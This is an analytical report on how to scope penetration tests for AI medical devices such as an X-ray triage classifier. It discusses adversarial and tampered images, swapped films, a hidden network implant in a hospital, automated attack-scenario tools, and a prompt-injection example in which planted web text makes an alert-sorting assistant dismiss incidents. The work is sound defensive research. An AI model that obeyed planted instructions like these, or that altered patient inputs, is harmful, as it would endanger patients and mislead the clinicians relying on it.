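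The tester can avoid much of this difficulty by starting with films that radiologists have already diagnosed. If the tester then changes the pixels too little for anyone to see, the diagnosis still holds and nobody has to judge the altered image again. Gilmer and colleagues mention this as a legitimate use of tiny changes.

However, according to the same paper, tiny changes are also the least realistic kind. An attacker may prefer to crop the film, darken it or draw over it. A small pneumothorax (collapsed lung) may show only as a faint line near the edge of the lung, and cropping can remove that line. The software would then be correct to report no pneumothorax. In tests that use such alterations, a radiologist must therefore confirm that the pneumothorax is still visible.

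Allahbakhsh and colleagues, whose preprint makes the fullest case for the wide scope, accept that a team may need experts in adversarial machine learning and in the field where the system is used, alongside security specialists. This answers the objection in principle, but adding those experts makes the test more expensive, and a manufacturer may find it simpler to have the validation study team do the work on doctored films. The narrow scope is reasonable on this point as long as someone does that work.

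### Changing the result instead of the image

A more serious objection is that an attacker may have simpler options than designing a special input to fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a popular scenario in which someone puts specially designed stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. They note that the attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and fools the model every time. They make the same point about a checkpoint that uses face recognition, where a good disguise would deceive both the guard and the camera, but specially patterned glasses would deceive only the camera.

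On the triage product, the easiest attack depends on what the attacker controls:

- Someone who controls the gateway can change "urgent" to "routine" after the model has finished.
- Someone who controls only the link between the PACS and the gateway can replace the film with a healthy stranger's and keep the patient's details. The model then scores the stranger's film correctly, and the radiologist, who opens the original in the PACS, sees nothing odd when the patient's turn finally comes.
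- Someone who controls the X-ray machine can paint out the pneumothorax before the film reaches the archive, in which case the radiologist may miss it too.

None of these attackers has an obvious reason to compute subtle changes to the pixels.

Supporters of the wide scope can reply that access to the films does not always bring access to the results. An outside clinic that refers patients to the hospital may be able to send films to the PACS but have no rights over the worklist. The manufacturer can also sign its priority messages so that the worklist rejects altered ones, but the product has to accept films in order to score them. As conventional security makes the rest of the system safer, films account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

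Still, the outside clinic could also send a stranger's film, or one with the pneumothorax painted out. An attacker would prefer to fool the model alone only in a fairly narrow set of cases, such as when they want to delay many patients without leaving any film that looks wrong. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers needed to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. The triage product is not clearly one either. Nobody looks at a copy altered on the link to the gateway, so the changes can be obvious. A film altered before it reaches the archive only has to look like a genuine X-ray, because the radiologist has no original to compare it with.

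The argument that attackers have easier options lowers the priority of imperceptible changes, but it does not justify ignoring the path the image takes. Performance validation would not reveal a swapped film, for example, because every film in the study is genuine. A tester who looked only for crashes and stolen privileges could miss it as well. Anyone who relies on this argument should have testers try those easier options, which includes checking whether the film the model scores is the film the machine took.

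### How real attackers behave

The remaining argument for the narrow scope is about evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning. Gradients measure how each small change to an input would change the model's output, and many published attacks depend on them. The paper has some credibility with practitioners because its authors included staff of Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence as well as academics.

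When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority differed from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

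In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Human effort is a large part of an attack's cost, but researchers almost never count it. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

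*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so the claim is not an independent finding. It adds that attackers normally cannot see a deployed model's gradients, and that outsiders are not meant to query intrusion detectors. Both points would apply to the triage model unless someone stole the model file or a working account on the cloud service.

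This evidence supports the narrow scope less than the paper's title suggests. The simple tactics still targeted the model, and Apruzzese and colleagues stress that such old techniques can evade modern systems. Their findings give testers a reason to begin with crude alterations, but not to leave the model out of the test. The sample consisted of pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would not have included a page that an attacker had tuned until the detector confidently passed it. Incident databases similarly contain only what somebody noticed. The researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

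An attacker can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection and describes an adversary who tries random changes, keeps whichever works best and repeats the process. Gilmer and colleagues used an even simpler attack on a handwritten-digit model that other researchers had trained to withstand small changes. They drew a line at a random angle across each image and, without any knowledge of the model's internals, needed a median of six queries to find an error. That figure does not apply to chest X-rays, because digits are much easier to experiment on, but the experiment shows that a crude attack can succeed where a sophisticated one has failed.

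The phishing data are also weak evidence of how often anyone would attack a medical triage product, by simple means or any other. Detectors for phishing, spam and malware examine material that criminals write, whereas chest X-rays come from patients and radiographers, so an attacker would have to get into the imaging process before altering one.

### Penetration as induced behaviour

The argument for the wide scope rests on the device's purpose. A hospital buys the triage product so that radiologists see urgent films early. If an outsider can prevent that, even without breaking into a server, the hospital has a security problem.

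Allahbakhsh and colleagues turn this idea into a definition of penetration for AI-enabled systems: "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior that violates one or more operational objectives", which the tester must show under an explicit threat model. "AI-governed behavior" covers everything that a trained model materially shapes, including the order of the worklist as well as the score. An operational objective is an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve in normal use and under attack.

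An attack is "feasible" only if the attacker can take every step with the access specified in the threat model. Altering the model's parameters counts if the threat model includes an intruder in the system where the manufacturer stores its models, but not if the attacker has only an outside user's access. Mistakes caused by noise, ambiguous images or gaps in the training data do not count, because nobody induced them.

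Under this definition, software that misses a pneumothorax on an unaltered film has not been penetrated, even if the patient is badly harmed. The same is true if it misses the pneumothorax because a badly adjusted X-ray machine produced a dark film. But suppose the threat model includes someone at a referring clinic who can send films to the hospital. A tester with the same access alters a film that the software had marked "urgent" and sends it in. The software marks the altered film "routine", although the pneumothorax is still plain to a radiologist. The tester has then penetrated the device, even though no server, password or program was compromised.

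Defenders of the narrow scope may answer that the radiologist reads every film anyway. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat human review as a control that can fail and that testers should examine. They also count indirect violations, in which the system contributes materially to a person's failure. This seems right for triage, because the software affects only when a person looks at the film. But it also means the finding depends on the hospital. Where radiologists read every film within ten minutes, the altered film might cause no violation.

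Read literally, the definition is also too narrow. The paper presents conventional penetration as a special case, but the definition would leave out an intruder who copies patients' films from the training store, since that theft does not change anything the model does. The authors clearly do not intend this, because they repeat that conventional testing remains necessary. A manufacturer should therefore use their definition alongside the conventional one, not in place of it.

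### The workflow, applied to the triage product

Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose six steps. The applications to the triage product below are illustrative.

1. Define the operational objectives. "The system should be safe" is too vague to test. A usable objective would be that nobody outside the manufacturer can turn an "urgent" film into a "routine" one while the pneumothorax remains visible.
2. Map the behaviour that the model shapes. Here the chain runs from the score to the priority, then to the patient's place in the worklist and the moment when the radiologist opens the film. A wrong score may be harmless if something later in the chain corrects it.
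3. Identify the places where an attacker could influence that behaviour, and match them to attackers. A referring clinic can send films, a hospital insider may be able to alter the archive, and a supplier might tamper with a software library. Hospitals also influence future versions through the films and reports they contribute each year.
4. Decide in advance what counts as failure and how severe it would be. If the cut-off for "urgent" were 0.5, an attack that lowered a score from 0.92 to 0.70 would change nothing for the patient, while a fall to 0.08 would.
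5. Run the scenarios. The testers first confirm that the system handles the untouched input correctly, then introduce the alteration by a route that the attacker could use, and repeat the trial on different films.
6. Report the whole chain. "The model was fooled" is too vague for Allahbakhsh and colleagues. They want the threat model, the objective, the attacker's way in, the scenario, the behaviour that followed, the violation, the success rate and test conditions, the impact and the proposed remedy.

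The test has five possible outcomes. These are perhaps the most useful part of the scheme for a manufacturer, because they cover results that are worrying but do not amount to a break-in.

| Outcome | What the testers have shown | Example with a pneumothorax film |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack that violates an objective | Altered films sent from a clinic's account repeatedly come back as "routine" |
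| Conditional penetration | The attack works only under certain settings or permissions | It works only at hospitals that accept outside films without checking the sender |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The attacker can influence the model, but no objective fails | Scores fall, but the films stay "urgent" |
| Non-security model failure | The model is wrong, but the testers establish no feasible attack | The software misses the pneumothorax on an untouched film |
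| No observed penetration | The tested scenarios did not succeed | Every altered film stays "urgent" |

In the fourth outcome, the testers record the miss and pass it to the people responsible for performance. This addresses the complaint that broad tests confuse inaccuracy with exploitation.

The first step is a harder problem, because the manufacturer presumably writes the objective, or at least agrees to it, and can choose one that the device cannot fail. The software would meet the objective "a radiologist reads every film" even if it put every film showing a collapsed lung at the bottom of the reading list. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives depend on context and are partly value judgements, and they list specifying objectives as an open research problem. A partial safeguard is to fix the objective before testing and print it in the report, where a reviewer can see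 if it is too easy.

The paper is also purely conceptual, with no experiment to show how often such tests find something that a conventional test would miss. Its worked example, from network security, involves an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for human analysts. An attacker plants instructions on a web page that the assistant will read, telling it to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows these instructions, a serious incident may never reach an analyst.

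The assistant and the X-ray triage classifier both decide what a busy specialist looks at first, but their inputs come from different sources. The assistant reads material that attackers routinely write, such as file names and web addresses, whereas the classifier's films normally come from hospital staff. An attacker therefore has an obvious feasible path to fooling the assistant, while someone would have to demonstrate such a path for the X-ray product.

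### What OWASP asks testers to do

Practitioners' guidance partly supports both views. The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation, has 32 tests, of which 14 are for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. The model tests include evasion, poisoned training sets, membership inference and model inversion. The infrastructure tests cover supply-chain tampering, theft of the model during development, and poisoning during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

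A manufacturer could not adopt the whole list as the scope of a penetration test. The tests for data diversity, explainability and over-reliance on AI are worth doing but do not require an attacker. Others, such as tests for prompt injection, do not apply to the triage classifier.

Another OWASP publication, *AI security testing*, is more directly relevant to the dispute. It divides the work into conventional security testing (which it equates with penetration testing), model performance validation, and AI security testing, in which testers simulate attacks on the model. It places evasion in AI security testing and lists it among the threats to test for "beyond conventional security testing". By these definitions, supporters of the narrow scope are correct that fooling the model is not part of a penetration test, but they are wrong if they conclude that performance validation will cover it.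 OWASP gives validation a different security role, because rerunning a fixed set of inputs can reveal that poisoning has permanently altered the model's behaviour.

Much of the disagreement could therefore be about what to call the work. If a manufacturer does the same work on doctored films in a separate study, patients are equally well protected. But splitting the work carries a practical risk, as the swapped film shows. The security testers may assume that the study covers everything to do with images, while the study team may load films straight into the model and never examine how they get there. In its advice on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software), OWASP recommends combining the two kinds of testing and tells testers to report any untested threats as findings. The same rule would suit an X-ray classifier.

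### Three questions of fact

Once both sides accept that ordinary errors do not count as penetrations and that somebody must test the path the image takes, their remaining disagreement is mostly about facts.

Whether testers must try to fool the model depends on whether attackers can reach its input and whether a wrong output would then harm a patient. If the only people who could alter a film could already rewrite the worklist, a manufacturer would lose little by leaving doctored films out of the penetration test. If a referring clinic, a compromised X-ray machine or an intruder on the hospital network could alter films without directly changing the results, that would be the feasible path that Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition requires. The harm also needs evidence, because a radiologist eventually reads every film.

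A single feasible and repeatable attack proves that the model has a weakness, but it is less clear what the manufacturer learns when testers try for two weeks and fail. If the manufacturer learns very little from a failed attempt, the money might be better spent on other parts of the test.

A penetration test may not be able to cover data poisoning. OWASP lists tests for poisoned training sets, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues include poisoning among their scenarios, but Blue Goat Cyber offers such scenarios only "where access permits". A tester who receives the finished triage product has neither the training films nor the labels, and would not know the trigger for a backdoor. Even a manufacturer that accepts the wide scope for doctored films may therefore need another way to examine its training data.

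## The view that the device's own threat model should set the boundary

A third view is that no class of attack should be in or out of scope by default, because whether an attacker can reach a model's input and whether a wrong output would harm anyone depend on the device. The manufacturer includes an attack if someone has a plausible way to carry it out and success could harm a patient. Otherwise, the manufacturer leaves it out and records why. Two devices with nearly identical classifiers could therefore have different scopes if one accepts images from outside clinics and the other accepts them only from its own scanner.

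Using the device's own threat model to set the boundary is close to the threat mitigation testing that the FDA already recommends. A discussion paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI does not require an entirely new approach to risk. Manufacturers can extend their existing threat models to cover the AI components.

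### From a threat model to a list of tests

*There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most regulators require threat modelling for medical devices but none prescribes a method. In the loosest method, the team answers four questions: what it is building, how that could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the resulting work is good enough. MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) applies these questions to medical devices. The FDA paid for the playbook, but the playbook states that it is not agency guidance.

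Tests help to answer the last question. For a tester to act on a threat, the threat model has to specify the attacker, the access they start with, each step from there to the model, the change in the output and the consequence for the patient. For the triage product, a clerk at a referring clinic might send in an altered film, which the software marks "routine", so the patient waits. From this, the tester knows to ask for a clinic's account, send films by the clinic's usual route, and count the attack as successful only if the priority changes while the collapsed lung remains visible. The same threat suggests testing whether the clinic's account can send a film under another patient's name, which needs no machine learning.

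Other threats do not suit a penetration test. Testers with two weeks cannot simulate a customer hospital sending false reports for several years, so the manufacturer would have to assign that threat to someone else, such as an auditor. The list of threats will therefore be longer than the list of penetration tests, and the manufacturer should record who examines each threat and how.

When the manufacturer excludes an attack, an outsider should be able to check the reason. It should state:

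- which condition fails, the path or the harm ("low risk" does not say)
- what evidence supports this ("the hospital network is trusted" is an assumption, whereas a failed attempt to send a film from an unauthorised machine is evidence)
- who has to keep it true, since this may be the hospital or a supplier
- where else someone examines the threat, if anywhere
- what change would reopen the question

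For the triage product, the manufacturer could explain the exclusion of prompt injection in three easily checked lines, stating that the classifier accepts pixels and returns a number, that a design review confirmed that no component treats text as instructions, and that the manufacturer will reconsider the exclusion if it adds a language model.

Lack of permission is a different kind of reason for leaving a system out of a test. Chase and colleagues note that manufacturers may find it hard to test cloud services run by other companies, because the testers have to follow those companies' rules of engagement. A manufacturer may have to exclude the cloud provider's systems, but an attacker might still be able to get in, so the report should list them as untested. It should also list any attacks that the manufacturer left out to save money.

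### Why the analysis has to cover the whole system

A security team can examine every component separately and still miss an attack that combines them. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this, using the example of an app that predicts a diabetic patient's blood glucose and recommends insulin. Suppose a flaw in the glucose meter lets an attacker change its readings, while a flaw in the patient's phone only lets the attacker read data. The phone's flaw looks minor by itself, but the phone holds the patient's meal times and recent doses, which help the attacker choose false readings that the model will accept.

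The app's manufacturer had not disclosed its algorithm, so the researchers attacked a published neural network that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, using recorded data from six patients. Their attacker could change only the readings from the continuous glucose monitor, and tried to make the model predict high blood sugar when the patient's was normal or low, which could lead to a fatal overdose of insulin. When patients were fasting and their blood sugar was normal, the attack succeeded in 67.4 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the patient. When their blood sugar was low after a meal, it succeeded in 28 to 100 per cent.

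These figures are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. The researchers required every false reading to lie above the threshold for high blood sugar, and a model that forecasts glucose from recent readings ought to forecast a high value when it receives high ones. They altered recorded data instead of intercepting a real Bluetooth link, and relied on earlier research for the claim that an attacker could intercept one. They knew of no real attack on such a system.

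The case is more useful for deciding where to test. An attacker who can replace the input outright, as with the swapped X-ray film, has little need to exploit the model's weaknesses, so testers should spend their time on the link from the meter.

Elnawawy and colleagues also surveyed 20 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, from 13 medical specialties. One was IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers had assessed the security of the software but not of the camera, which came with a Windows 7 computer that had known flaws. The researchers add, without giving figures, that firms offering penetration tests for medical devices test each device in isolation, not as part of the connected system.

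They find similar gaps in common methods of risk assessment. STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six types of threat, puts every way of altering a glucose reading under "tampering". Failure modes and effects analysis, an older engineering method, covers the failure of each component but not how the failure spreads to the model's prediction.

### STPA-Sec, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety-engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control rather than just broken parts. STPA-Sec adds an attacker who causes the failure on purpose. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, apply it to d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. The analysis runs backwards from the harm:

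1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes that nobody can accept, such as the death of a patient.
2. **Hazards.** They identify states of the system that could lead to a loss. For d-Nav, Mitra and colleagues chose hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar.
3. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of what controls what, and of the information each controller relies on. A glucose meter sends readings over Wi-Fi and the internet to the model, which may run in the cloud or on the phone. The app then shows a dose to the patient or sends it to an insulin pump.
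4. **Unsafe control actions.** They ask when a normal action becomes dangerous. A dose that is right after a large meal may be far too high before one, so the unsafe action here is giving excess insulin.
5. **Attack scenarios.** They work out how an attacker could bring about that action, and then set constraints to prevent it. One constraint might be that the app must reject any reading whose source it cannot verify.

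The scenario for d-Nav has nine steps. The attacker finds the patient's Wi-Fi network, exploits a flaw in the router, enters the network, gets between the meter and the cloud server, and reads and changes the data. The attacker has to calculate a false reading that will make the patient hypoglycaemic. The model then makes a wrong prediction, the dose calculator recommends too much insulin, and the patient or the pump administers it. The scenario works only if the patient's router has a particular unpatched flaw. A language model wrote the steps from the researchers' description of the system, and it labels the calculation a "model inversion attack" without explaining how the attacker would do it. The attacker may not need such an attack if a plausible high reading would be enough.

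The losses the manufacturer lists in the first step have a large effect on the scope. If it lists only physical injury, the analysis will never cover the theft of patients' films. If it lists only deaths, the analysis may not cover a delayed diagnosis.

### What SAMD found in five devices

Manufacturers know enough about their products to complete the first three steps, but many lack the security expertise needed for the last two. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates much of that work. The tool treats every component of the system as a possible point for injecting false data into the model while the device is in use, but it does not cover poisoned training data.

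The analyst gives the tool the control structure, a description of the device, the type of model it contains, and the attacks known to work on that type. The tool searches the device's documents for the technologies it uses, such as operating systems, communication protocols and software libraries. It looks up each one in the CVE database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and takes the ten most recent entries. A language model selects the entries that could let an attacker alter the data the device's model receives. The researchers checked this selection by hand, and a language model then wrote an attack scenario for each confirmed entry in five fixed stages: reconnaissance, gaining access, privilege escalation, attack execution and impact.

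Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five devices that the FDA had cleared.

| Device | What it does | Example of an entry point | Vulnerabilities the tool selected | Confirmed by the researchers | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | Wi-Fi link | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | Ethernet connection | 8 | 6 | 100% |
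| IDx-DR v2.3 | Detects diabetic eye disease | DICOM viewer | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos for transfer or freezing | People who use the system | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | Monitoring camera | 17 | 8 | 100% |

IDx-DR is the most like the triage product, since it also classifies medical images that arrive as DICOM files. SAMD found 11 technologies in the device's documents and 54 catalogue entries for them, and selected 22 of those entries. In one of the resulting scenarios, the attacker studies the retinal camera and the DICOM format, then gets into the clinic's network, perhaps by phishing. The attacker next exploits a vulnerability in Sante DICOM Viewer Pro, a medical image viewer, to run code with higher privileges, and uses them to alter the exposure settings in the DICOM data. This makes the model misjudge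 the severity of the disease, and the clinician receives a wrong result.

A tester could not carry out this scenario as written. Someone would first need to establish whether customers install that viewer, whether images pass through it on the way to the model, and whether IDx-DR accepts images altered there. The fourth stage is also unclear, because changing the exposure setting recorded in a file does not by itself change the picture. The attacker would presumably have to brighten or darken the pixels. Still, the scenario gives the manufacturer a specific path to investigate. Hallajiyan and colleagues suggest several responses, including authenticating the DICOM data and restricting the use of that viewer with the model. If the manufacturer stopped supporting the viewer, it would have a good reason to leave this path out of the test.

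The researchers checked the tool's results by reading the vulnerability descriptions. The tool retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as relevant. The researchers agreed with 36 of those, so more than a third of its selections were false alarms. They also read a random 22 of the 108 it rejected and found none relevant. This is limited evidence that the tool missed nothing, because if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

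The researchers checked the scenarios mostly with two other language models, which both had to rate every step correct. The paper reports an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent, but this is the mean of the five devices' percentages, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. The figures in the table imply that the models accepted 32 of the 36 scenarios, or 89 per cent. The models only compared the scenarios with written descriptions, and nobody tried the scenarios on a device. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the output.

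SAMD can miss a path for several reasons. The public documents had no information about firmware or sensitivity to electromagnetic interference for any of the five devices. Taking only the ten most recent entries leaves out older vulnerabilities, which may still matter in hospitals with old equipment. Most importantly, the catalogue lists flaws in products, and some attackers do not need a flaw. For example, the clerk who is allowed to send films from a referring clinic can reach the triage model by a path that no search of the catalogue would reveal.

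### Recalls, adverse events and known vulnerabilities

Mitra and colleagues also searched the FDA's public databases for problems with AI-enabled devices. They found more than 1,460 adverse event reports from 2015 to 2024, of which about 92 per cent concerned malfunctions and 7.8 per cent injuries. The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports, and another 103 reports concerned false negatives. About 60.7 per cent of all the reports involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. In one case, a heart monitor's algorithm marked an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. One recall affected 126,271 units of a blood glucose system whose app could record the same reading twice.

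None of the paper's examples for AI-enabled devices was an attack. The paper describes two cybersecurity recalls, one affecting over 90,000 insulin pump users and the other over 64,000 pumps, but both concerned unauthorized control of a pump, not ways of fooling a model. The paper's counts cannot show how often the devices fail because they do not account for how often the devices were used. The type of problem was not available in 295 reports, and Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that finding the root causes would require in-depth investigation. An attack that looked like an ordinary malfunction could be among the reports undetected.

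The reports are more useful for judging harm than likelihood. If an accidental false negative has delayed a patient's treatment, one caused by an attacker could do the same. Before a manufacturer excludes an attack because a wrong output would be harmless, it should therefore look for such reports about similar devices.

The paper summarises the researchers' earlier review of 140 vulnerability records from 1999 to 2018 that potentially concerned medical devices. The most common weaknesses were poor password and authentication handling, weak access control, privilege escalation and buffer overflows, and 18 of the vulnerabilities had publicly available exploits. A conventional penetration test looks for all of these weaknesses, which could also give an attacker access to the model's input. The test's findings can therefore help decide whether doctored inputs belong in the scope.

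### What manufacturers and hospitals told MITRE

For the MITRE paper, Chase and colleagues interviewed manufacturers, hospitals and other care providers, consultants and security vendors, and they report the answers in general terms. It was not generally clear to manufacturers and hospitals where AI's benefits would outweigh the risks it might introduce, and both were very careful about using it in roles that directly involve treatment. Some manufacturers thought hospitals and clinicians might struggle to see the benefit. The interviews did not cover AI-generated code in devices or what happens to an AI-enabled device at the end of its life.

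Manufacturers were also worried about unpredictable behaviour. According to the paper, many AI systems can give different outputs for identical inputs, though this applies much more to language models than to the triage classifier. The threat model should specify which kind of model the device contains, because a tester may need to repeat an attack on a language model many times to learn how often it works.

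The paper's distinction between locked and adaptive models is more useful. The manufacturer trains a locked model offline and releases it as a version that others can test, as in the triage product. An adaptive model keeps learning during use, which may bypass some of the usual checks and expose it to poisoned data. Someone who can send it inputs may also be able to influence its later outputs, so a single path could bring both evasion and poisoning into the threat model.

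Chase and colleagues advise manufacturers to look closely at where data cross a trust boundary, for example on the way to a cloud-based model. They also suggest testing a selected set of altered inputs to find the more obvious problems, and say that manual red teaming, in which experts play the attacker, may be effective for finding problems that automated tests miss. This advice supports attacking the model in some cases, but the manufacturer still has to decide which.

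### Problems with letting the threat model decide

The manufacturer writes the threat model, pays for the test and saves money if the scope is narrow. If its threat model assumes that the hospital network is trustworthy, it could exclude from the test all attacks that start at the X-ray machine, without testing any of them.

This can happen without bad faith. Thompson and colleagues gave 12 medical device security experts descriptions of two mock devices and asked them to identify threats. The experts switched between strategies rather than working through a list in order, and they drew heavily on personal experience, so another expert might well have identified different threats. The paper also cites a study in which people who used the same method on the same system got very different results, and another in which people made assumptions mainly to exclude threats and save effort. Thompson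 and colleagues saw some of this too, although 12 interviews cannot show how common it is.

Independent review would help if it happens before the manufacturer fixes the scope. The FDA asks how independent the testers were, but independent testers who receive a finished list can do little about what is missing from it. Testers should be able to read the threat model, challenge its assumptions and add threats, ideally with a clinician who knows how people use the device. Thompson and colleagues, on a poster about their study, recommend connecting threat modelling with the safety risk process and prompting people to consider harm to many patients at once. That prompt would be valuable for the triage product because one model serves every customer.

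Likelihood is also hard to estimate, because nobody has the data to predict how often someone will attack a chest X-ray classifier. A manufacturer that excludes altered films because the chance is "one in a million" has made up the number. The usual solution is to score exploitability, meaning how much access, skill and effort an attack would take. The FDA's final guidance recommends this for security risks instead of estimating probabilities. Testers can check whether a clinic's account is enough to send an altered film, even though they can't determine how many clerks would want to send one.

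Exploitability scores have limits as well. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the best-known scheme, applies to vulnerabilities already found. As the practitioner's blog post *PASTA, Attack Trees, Did We Do a Good Job* points out, a team still designing a device has only suspected weaknesses to score. Elnawawy and colleagues complain that CVSS rates a loss of availability in a glucose system the same way as one in a web application, although users can adjust the score to their setting. Exploitability scores also don't capture motive, but this is less of a problem for deciding what to test, because an attack that takes little skill or effort is usually also easy for testers to try.

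The rule could also exclude almost nothing. SAMD found at least one confirmed vulnerability for each of the five devices. If a flaw in any compatible product counts as a plausible path, nearly every connected device will need tests with false inputs, and the third view will be almost the same as the wide scope. To avoid this, the manufacturer has to judge plausibility by the equipment that customers actually use. That is difficult when customers choose their own cameras, meters and phones, so a manufacturer that wants a narrower scope may have to support fewer products.

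Finally, a path that was closed when the manufacturer wrote the threat model may open later. Of the 36 vulnerabilities that Hallajiyan and colleagues confirmed, 35 dated from 2025, and 14 had no patch when they checked. A threat model from 2024 could not have included those 35. Repeating the search is cheap, at least with a tool. The paper estimates that a person would need 5.5 hours to analyse IDx-DR, while SAMD took about three minutes. (The paper's own figures for each vulnerability would give nearly nine, which is still cheap.)

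However, such a search would not reveal that a hospital had begun to accept films from outside clinics. The manufacturer could require customers to report this, and could program the gateway to flag films whose headers name an unfamiliar institution. These measures would detect an ordinary change of practice, but not an attacker who forges the header.

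## Whether attackers can reach the model's input and harm a patient

In most studies of attacks on medical images, the attacker already has access to the image. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, also tested how an attacker could get that access by carrying out a penetration test of a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's full permission. They also wrote software that adds or removes lung cancer in CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images made up of many slices). Hospital networks may have improved since 2019, but the study remains valuable because it tested an attacker's route to the scans in a working hospital.

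### A device under the floor

The researchers configured a Raspberry Pi, a computer small enough to hold in one hand, to pass network traffic along without identifying itself as a separate machine. They glued a 3D-printed logo of the scanner's manufacturer to it to attract less attention. They waited at night for the cleaning staff to open the doors, then found the CT room and connected the device between the scanner's workstation and the PACS network. They hid it under an access panel in the floor. The installation took 30 seconds, and afterwards they could reach the device over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

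The researchers scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept scans. The workstation sent the images over the network twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal web viewer. The other went to the archive over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic, but its contents were also readable. Within ten minutes, the researchers also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff. The hospital's PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

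In the triage product, the corresponding point of attack is the link between the X-ray machine and the PACS. An attacker there could alter a film before anyone saw it, and the archive, the gateway and the model would all receive the altered version. The attacker would not need to exploit a flaw in anything the manufacturer made. A manufacturer that excludes altered films because "the hospital network is trusted" is making the same assumption that proved false in this hospital.

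This attack took place at only one hospital, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is, and it required someone to enter the building. Mirsky and colleagues list several routes that don't require entry, including phishing a staff member and breaking in through a partner clinic. In a quick search, they also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. Those counts are old, and attackers can't necessarily break into an exposed server.

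### What the altered scans did to radiologists and a model

The tampering software uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre, and uses a network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide the blur and pastes the cube back. It injects cancer with a network trained on lung nodules at least 10 millimetres across, and removes it with one trained on harmless nodules smaller than 3 millimetres.

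Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any had been tampered with. The scans came from a public research collection, not from the hospital's network. Thirty had cancers injected, 30 had cancers removed, and 20 were untouched. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of the injected scans, and no cancer in 81 of their 90 readings of the scans with removals. (The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 94 per cent for removals, but the rate calculated from its table of results by patient is 90 per cent.) On the untouched scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings.

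The researchers then told the three readers about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. According to the paper's introduction, injections still fooled them 60 per cent of the time and removals 87 per cent, but a later section gives 70 and 90 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference, though counting the model as a fourth reader that was wrong every time would produce the higher figures. Both sets of percentages come from only five scans with injections and five with removals.

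The model had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer in 2017. According to the paper's text, the tampering fooled it completely, but the table shows that it still found cancer in four of the 30 scans from which cancer had been removed.

None of this is evidence about small perturbations, such as the invisible pixel changes in the doctored film. When the software removes a cancer, the scan no longer shows one, so a model that reports no cancer is correct about that scan. A model that no perturbation could fool would give the same answer. Later papers sometimes do not make this distinction. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image models, describes the CT attack as "adversarial noise".

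The distinction affects the scope because the remedies differ, and retraining the model would not help here. Mirsky and colleagues recommend encrypting the traffic and having the scanner digitally sign each scan so that software can detect any later change. The DICOM format already has a place for such signatures, although the researchers had not seen a PACS that used them. A conventional tester can check both measures.

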